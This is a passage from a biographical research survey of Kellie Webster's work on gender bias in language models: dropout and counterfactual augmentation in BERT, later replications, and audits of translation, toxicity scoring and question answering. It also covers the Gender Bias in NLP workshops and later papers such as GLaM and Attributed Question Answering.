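Dropout and augmentation both reduced the WinoGender and sentence similarity correlations in both models. Dropout reduced BERT's WinoGender correlation more, but it lowered coreference F1 by five points, while augmentation lowered it by one.

Results on the other measures were less favourable. Neither method improved results on Bias-in-Bios. The team had found incorrect labels in that dataset, but also suggested that identifying men's and women's professions equally well may require a model to encode differences in how biographies describe men and women. A model that encoded nothing about gender would score zero on the other three measures. On ALBERT, both DisCo scores rose with either method. Augmentation also barely changed BERT's DisCo score for names, probably because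 the list of swapped words did not include names.

The evidence for dropout has two other weaknesses. The table compares the public BERT with a copy that had both more dropout and more training, so it does not separate their effects. The team also tried several combinations of dropout rates and reported the one with the lowest correlations, which would tend to exaggerate the benefit.

### Names left out of training, and relearning

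A list of gendered words can never be complete, so the team tested whether augmentation also affects words not on it. They swapped only first names beginning with A to M, then calculated DisCo scores separately for those names and for names beginning with N to Z. The replacement name could have the same gender as the original, the opposite gender or a gender chosen at random.

Random replacement worked best. It reduced the DisCo score from 3.9 to 1.2 for names seen in training, from 2.5 to 2.0 for unseen names, and from 1.1 to 0.8 for nouns. Webster and colleagues took this as a sign that augmentation weakens associations with a general concept of gender, not just with particular names. The evidence for this is weak, because the score for unseen names fell only a little with random replacement and rose slightly, to 2.6, with same-gender replacement.

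The team also tested whether fine-tuning would undo the changes, since fine-tuning data contains gendered patterns of its own. As BERT learned the sentence similarity task, its gender correlation generally rose with its accuracy. But the correlation stayed lower in the models with dropout or augmentation than in the public one. In another test, the team froze some of BERT's 24 layers so that fine-tuning could not change them. With many layers frozen, the dropout model became less accurate, which suggests that dropout had removed some useful information. The augmented model remained as accurate as the public one.

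Google released the altered models under the name Zari, after an Afghan Muppet created to show that a girl can do as much as anyone else. According to Webster's blog post, they were available by 23 October 2020.

The paper ends by recommending that developers test models for unintended associations, be careful with apparently harmless settings such as dropout, and prefer general remedies. The hope was that a general remedy would let developers correct a model once, during pre-training, and benefit in every later use. Webster's post added that these techniques were not enough on their own, and that any deployed model needs rigorous testing for the ways people will use it.

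### Later tests of the two methods

The best evidence for augmentation comes from *The MultiBERTs* (2021), by Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, who were also at Google and included Tenney and Pavlick from the 2020 team. They pre-trained BERT Base 25 times with different random seeds and found WinoGender correlations between 0.1 and 0.7. They then trained each copy for another 50,000 steps on Webster and colleagues' augmented data. Comparing each copy before and after this extra training removes most of the effect of the seed. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), with almost no change in accuracy.

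Sellam and colleagues also pre-trained 25 new models from scratch on the augmented data, as Webster and colleagues had done. These had an average correlation of 0.192, but the advantage over the short extra training was not statistically significant (p = 0.132). Training from scratch took two million steps, 40 times as many as the extra training, so the extra training looks like the better choice for anyone who already has a model. Sellam and colleagues did not test dropout.

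*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) tested both methods with three measures. SEAT measures whether a model's representations link words for men and words for women to different concepts, such as career and family. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs count how often a model rates a stereotypical sentence as more likely than an alternative. The ideal score is 0 on SEAT and 50% on the other two.

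| Gender test | BERT | With augmentation | With dropout | GPT-2 | With augmentation | With dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT | 0.620 | 0.722 | 0.765 | 0.113 | 0.480 | 0.476 |
| StereoSet (%) | 60.28 | 59.61 | 60.66 | 62.65 | 64.02 | 63.35 |
| CrowS-Pairs (%) | 57.25 | 56.11 | 55.34 | 56.87 | 56.87 | 57.63 |

Both methods made the SEAT scores worse. On the other tests, the changes were small and inconsistent, and none of the GPT-2 scores improved. These results suggest that neither method is a general remedy, but they do not contradict the WinoGender results, because the tests measure different things.

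The tests are also doubtful. SEAT found no significant bias in the original GPT-2, which Meade and colleagues considered a reason to distrust the test. A model that chose at random would score a perfect 50% on StereoSet, so a method can appear to reduce bias just by making a model worse at language. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT that were identical except for the random seed, and these differed by 3.35 points on StereoSet's overall score, more than the gap between the top six models on its public leaderboard.

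A method may also change a system's answers while leaving the underlying associations in place. Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) tested this in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, using RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. They fine-tuned it on altered data, then froze the language model and retrained only the final layer on the original data. If the bias returned, the language model must still have contained it.

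In a task of identifying professions from biographies, balancing the numbers of men and women reduced one measure of bias from 0.76 to 0.32, but retraining raised it to 0.70. Counterfactual augmentation for coreference had a more lasting effect. It cut the difference in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences from 6.63 points to 2.30. After retraining, the difference was 3.67, compared with 6.07 for a model never trained on augmented data. This supports Webster and colleagues' finding that augmentation makes relearning less likely, although Orgad and colleagues applied it during fine-tuning instead of pre-training.

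### Do such tests predict behaviour in current models?

The 2020 experiments used models that people had to fine-tune for each task. People now mostly give language models written prompts and ask for much longer answers. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked whether short tests of gender and occupation predict how models behave when used this way. One of their tests used WinoBias, which resembles WinoGender. They compared the test results with what seven models wrote when asked for bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English.

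The model that was least biased on the short tests was also the least biased on the writing tasks no more often than expected by chance. The three writing tasks did not predict each other well either, so results from a more realistic test do not necessarily generalize. Seven models are a small sample, but the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a WinoGender score to choose a model for other purposes.

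Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, seem to have found the opposite. They measured how much more often a model chose each of 40 occupations when a WinoBias sentence contained a masculine pronoun instead of a feminine one. They did this first from the probabilities the model assigned to words, then from its answers to prompts. In Llama, Falcon and Mistral models, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher.

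The two findings are compatible because Sivakumar and colleagues compared occupations within one model, using the same sentences both times, while Lum and colleagues compared different models on different tasks. A high correlation also does not measure the size of the bias, as with the WinoGender measure. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference between masculine and feminine pronouns fell from 22.0% to 9.9% with prompts, and was only 2.7% when the sentence determined the answer. The associations remained, but they had much less influence when the model had better evidence. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, a 2026 paper on social status, makes the same distinction between an association that a model has learned and one that determines its answers.

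Models may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that such prompts led models to use "he" less and "they" more. A good score could therefore partly reflect familiarity with fairness tests, which was a much smaller concern with the models of 2020.

Gender bias still varies widely between models. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found a significant difference between its feminine and masculine scores for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not for Llama 4 Scout or Grok 4.1 Fast. On WinoGender, *The Confidence Trap* found that GPT-J-6B's confidence matched its accuracy better than that of any other model it tested, but the match was much worse for feminine pronouns than for masculine ones.

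*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) found that models further trained for medicine had the same tendencies as the originals, but slightly more bias. Developers who correct a model's bias during pre-training would therefore need to test it again after adapting it.

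## Audits of applications and later work on question answering

Between 2020 and 2022, Webster also co-wrote studies of machine translation, toxicity scoring for online comments, and question answering. In several of them, the researchers altered sentences, as in counterfactual data augmentation, but used the altered sentences to test systems rather than train them.

### Translation

An English writer can mention a nurse or a counsellor without revealing the person's gender. This is often impossible in French, German, Spanish and Russian, so a translation system has to choose a gender. In *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations*, Gonen and Webster (2020) searched for sentences in which the choice depends on the person's job or role.

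1. Their software took 29,330 sentences from a Reddit forum about careers and kept the 4,016 that mentioned exactly one person and gave no gender.
2. BERT suggested ten replacements for the word describing that person, which made 40,160 pairs of sentences.
3. Google Translate translated both sentences in each pair.
4. The software found the word for the person in each translation and flagged the pair if the two words had different genders.

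In one pair of sentences, the writer asks about the "chances of becoming a counselor" in one and a nurse in the other. The French translations used the masculine "conseiller" for counselor and the feminine "infirmière" for nurse.

The software flagged between 592 and 1,012 pairs, depending on the language. Many were false alarms caused by words whose gender never changes, such as the French "victime", which is feminine even when the victim is a man. Gonen and Webster found no dictionary good enough to remove these automatically, so people had to check the pairs by hand. The published test set has 100 confirmed pairs for each language except Russian, which has 59. It also has 100 unflagged pairs for comparison. In the confirmed French pairs, "nurse" became feminine all 36 times. The search also showed that "fighter" tended to become masculine, an association missing from earlier word lists.

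The method misses pairs in which both words become masculine, which was very common. Among the unflagged French examples, "manager" became masculine 685 times and feminine once. The number of flagged pairs therefore measures how often two roles receive different genders, not how often the system assumes a gender without evidence.

Neither translation in a flagged pair is wrong on its own. According to an abstract on Google's page *Kellie Webster*, the problem is the task itself, which requires a single translation even when the original doesn't specify gender. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) avoids this problem by translating German sentences labelled with the person's gender, so a mismatch counts as an error.

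Spanish speakers often leave out the subject pronoun, so "Trabaja en Madrid" can mean "He works in Madrid" or "She works in Madrid". A system that translates one sentence at a time may choose "he" even if the previous sentence was about a woman. In *Scalable Cross Lingual Pivots to Model Pronoun Gender for Translation*, Webster and Pitler (2020) used translations to label the gender of the omitted pronouns automatically, then fine-tuned BERT on the labels.

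The resulting classifier had an F1 of 92% on dropped feminine pronouns. Translation systems scored 30–51%, and BERT without the fine-tuning scored 54–71%. Webster and Pitler then gave the classifier's labels to a translation model, which could still translate each sentence separately. The 92% does not measure the pronouns in the finished translations.

### Disability and toxicity scores

Perspective API helps websites moderate comments by giving each one a score from 0 to 1. The score estimates the probability that a reader would find the comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2020) found that "I am a person with mental illness" scored 0.62, while "I am a tall person" scored 0.03. Webster is the fourth of the paper's six authors.

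For a more realistic test, the team took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases about disability. American guidelines recommend some of these phrases, such as "a person with depression", and advise against others, such as "an insane person". The recommended phrases raised the toxicity score by an average of 0.007 and the others by 0.057.

The average increase of 0.007 is tiny compared with the difference of 0.59 between the two short sentences. The effect is larger for some disabilities, but the average suggests that the short sentences exaggerate the effect in a typical comment. The higher scores for phrases like "an insane person" may also be partly justified, since many readers would find them offensive.

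Hutchinson and colleagues also asked BERT to complete sentences about people with and without disabilities. They put each suggested word into the sentence "A person is ..." and scored it with Google's sentiment model. Because this sentence didn't mention the disability, any bias in the sentiment model could not affect the result. For most of the disability phrases, a larger share of BERT's words had negative scores than for the sentences about people without disabilities.

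A plausible cause is the text such models learn from. In a public collection of online comments, human raters had marked 21% of the comments that mentioned mental illness as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Words about homelessness, guns and drugs were also unusually common in comments about mental illness. The team did not test this explanation by retraining a model on different text.

In practice, a filter could hide or delay harmless comments about disability, many of them by disabled people. Hutchinson and colleagues note that they studied only the English language and American norms, and say that disabled people should help decide what a fairer system would do. *Unpacking the Interdependent Systems of Discrimination* (2021) built on their work by examining disability together with other aspects of identity. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026)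 cites it in research on generated images.

### Word lists and language models

Replacing one phrase in a real sentence can produce nonsense, especially if the sentence mentions several people. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) tried using a language model to rewrite the whole sentence instead. Webster is the last of the six authors.

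They gave LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, a real comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". LaMDA produced up to 16 versions, and software chose the most promising one. In one comment, "Some people are born transgender" became "Some people are born left-handed". In another, LaMDA changed "Muslim woman" to "Jewish man" and headscarves to yarmulkes. Substituting words from a simple list might have changed the religion but left the headscarves.

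The team compared LaMDA with three other methods on 200 harmless comments about Islam. One method deleted all words on a list of Islam-related terms, and another replaced those words with Christian equivalents. The third, Polyjuice, was an earlier rewriting system based on GPT-2. Three of the authors judged whether each new comment was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, was still harmless and was similar enough in meaning to the original. The team then measured how much the acceptable versions changed the Perspective score.

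| Method | Acceptable versions | Average change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 33.0% | −0.17 |
| Replacing listed words | 84.5% | −0.08 |
| Polyjuice | 10.5% | Too few to measure |
| LaMDA | 62.3% | −0.15 |

Replacing listed words produced the most acceptable comments, but Fryer and colleagues argue that this method can miss problems. If a classifier treats all mentions of religion as slightly toxic, replacing Islam with Christianity will barely change the score. LaMDA's versions covered more subjects, so they could reveal this bias.

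The results only partly support this argument. Deleting words changed the scores slightly more than LaMDA did, although it worked mainly on easy sentences. The averages also come from different sets of comments, because each method failed on different ones. For comments about gay and transgender people, replacing words changed the scores more than LaMDA did, but those averages come from only ten and seven word-list versions.

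LaMDA's advantage was clearer on subjects where word lists work badly. For example, replacing "transgender athletes" with "cisgender athletes" still leaves a sentence about transgender issues, because people rarely use "cisgender" in any other context. However, the two methods were about equally successful on comments about transgender people, at 36.4% for LaMDA and 35.0% for the word list.

LaMDA also failed to remove the reference to Islam in more than a quarter of its versions, so people had to check them. The three raters were all white citizens of Western countries, and Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected which replacements the raters considered neutral. The researchers recommend a more diverse group of reviewers and say that generated sentences should add to other test data, not replace it.

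### Who the questions are about

Gor, Webster and Boyd-Graber (2021) audited question answering without altering sentences. In *Toward Deconfounding the Influence of Entity Demographics for Question Answering Accuracy*, they examined who the questions in four popular datasets were about and whether systems answered questions about some groups less accurately.

They used software to find the people mentioned in each question, its answer or its source article, then looked up their gender, nationality and profession in Wikidata, a public database. The questions in all four datasets were mostly about men. In the portions used for evaluation, women appeared in 28% of the questions about people in Natural Questions, which consists of Google searches. The figures were 20% in TriviaQA, 10% in a quiz competition dataset and 5% in SQuAD, which is based on Wikipedia articles. Americans appeared in 59%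 of the Natural Questions examples about people.

Despite this, the team found little evidence that systems were less accurate on questions about women or people from particular countries. Nationality had no statistically significant relationship with accuracy in any dataset, and gender had one only in Natural Questions. On that dataset, the system correctly answered 82% of questions about women, 71% of those about men, and 24% of those involving both, though there were only 38 questions in the last group.

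Gor and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of a correct answer. They controlled for signs of difficulty, such as whether a question had several possible answers. In Natural Questions, they then found no significant difference between questions about men and questions about women. The person's profession mattered more, and systems did worse on questions about scientists in two of the datasets.

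Gor and colleagues warn that the skew in the datasets could itself hide bias through Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a system correctly answers 90% of questions about male entertainers and 85% of those about female entertainers, and 60% of questions about male scientists and 50% of those about female scientists. If half of the questions about men and 90% of those about women are about entertainers, and the rest are about scientists, the system's overall accuracy is 75% for men and 81.5% for women, even though it is less accurate for women in both fields.

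Something like this could happen in Natural Questions, where many of the women are entertainers and there are too few women scientists to test separately. Small numbers also make differences hard to detect in SQuAD, whose evaluation portion has only about 60 questions involving women, so a moderate gap could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The team left out non-binary people because their numbers were also too small. The study is therefore good evidence that the datasets are skewed, but weaker evidence that the systems are fair.

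### The Gender Bias workshops

Webster co-organised the first three workshops on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing, from 2019 to 2021, including the one that hosted the GAP competition. For the 2020 workshop, the organisers asked every author to include a bias statement explaining how the work related to the social context in which people use language systems. Webster, Christian Hardmeier, Marta Costa-jussà, Will Radford and Su Lin Blodgett described the policy in *How to Write a Bias Statement* (2020).

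According to the abstract on Google's page *Kellie Webster*, each paper had a reviewer with a background in the humanities or social sciences who paid particular attention to the statement. The organisers reported that authors liked the policy and that several had received useful suggestions. Their own account does not show whether the statements changed the research.

In one example from the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' *The 3rd Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), Eva Vanmassenhove and Johanna Monti introduce an English–Italian test set that marks when a person's gender is ambiguous and gives every correct translation. In their bias statement, they say that translation systems can spread stereotypes by always choosing one gender for ambiguous sentences, without warning the user or offering a choice. An error rate alone would not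 express this value judgement.

Webster left the organising committee before the 2022 workshop. The new committee calls Webster "one of the main reasons for the success of this workshop" in the preface to the Association for Computational Linguistics volume *The 4th Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2022). The workshop received 18 or 19 submissions in each of its first three years and 33 in 2022. Webster and Kevin Robinson, also of Google Research, gave a keynote at the 2022 workshop on 15 July, but the programme does not include its title or an abstract.

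The workshop proceedings and Webster's publication pages contain no interviews and no statement of Webster's views on AI safety or existential risk.

### Large language models

Webster and 26 co-authors also wrote *GLaM* (2021), which introduced a family of large language models from Google. The largest has 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only about 97 billion of them for each token. Training it took about a third of the energy used to train OpenAI's GPT-3.

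The paper includes tests for gender bias, although it is not clear whether Webster worked on them. On WinoGender, the largest model correctly answered 70.8% of examples with "he" and 72.5% of those with "she". It was equally accurate whether or not an example fitted a stereotype. But when the researchers asked it to continue phrases such as "She was very", "pretty" was the most common description for "she" and was not among the top ten for "he". As in the 2020 experiments on BERT, a model could do well on one test of gender bias and still show a clear association on another.

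Webster's last listed papers are about making language models better at answering questions. *Query Refinement Prompts for Closed-Book Long-Form Question Answering* (Amplayo, Webster and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at a conference in 2023, studies questions with more than one good answer. For example, the answer to "When did movies start being made in color?" could be 1902, for the first film using any type of colour, or 1935, for the first feature made entirely in three-strip Technicolor.

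The team gave a model five example questions, each with a short list of possible meanings and their answers, followed by a full answer. The model then had to write a similar list for a new question before answering it, without looking anything up. To score an answer, the researchers tested whether another model could use it to answer each specific version of the question.

With this method, the F1 of Google's PaLM model rose from 18.6 to 25.3. Part of the improvement came from choosing examples similar to the new question, since doing this without the lists gave an F1 of 22.9. The lists did not help InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, whose F1 fell from 25.0 to 23.4.

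One of PaLM's answers illustrates a risk of relying on a model's memory. When asked what to call animals that live in water, PaLM answered that those with lungs are called marine mammals. Amplayo and colleagues treat this as a correct answer to a different interpretation of the question, but sea turtles have lungs and are not mammals.

*Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022) required systems to support every answer with a short passage from Wikipedia, which would make such a mistake easier to catch. Webster is the last of its 22 authors, who include Slav Petrov, a co-author of the 2020 paper on gendered correlations. According to the list of contributions, Webster "acted as TL", which probably means technical lead, and was one of the two main writers, with Michael Collins.

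In the paper's opening example, the question is "what is the order of the netflix marvel shows?" The system lists six series, from *Daredevil* to *The Punisher*, and cites a Wikipedia passage that gives the dates of all six. Human raters had to decide whether they could understand an answer and whether the passage fully supported it. Even this simple case leaves some doubt, because the passage says that *Daredevil* and *Jessica Jones* both began in 2015, and only the order in which it lists them suggests which came first.

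The best system searched for passages before answering, and a majority of raters judged its answer supported for 65.5% of questions. A system that used PaLM to answer from memory and then searched for a supporting passage reached 55.6%, even though PaLM was about 180 times the size of the other system's language model. The usual scoring method, which checks whether an answer exactly matches a stored one, would have reversed their order, with 41.1% for the first system and 49.5% for the one using PaLM. Some stored answers were out of date, and others were only one of several good answers.

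Bohnet and colleagues also tested an automatic substitute for the raters. Its scores for whole systems correlated at 0.96 with the raters' scores, but it was much less reliable on individual answers. Neither the raters nor the software judged whether the passage itself was true. The researchers left this out because they thought truth was too hard to judge for all but the simplest claims, and they wanted readers to be able to inspect the source themselves.

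Neither the ACL Anthology nor Google's page lists any work by Webster after 2023. Neither records a change of job, and a gap in publications is not evidence that Webster changed jobs.
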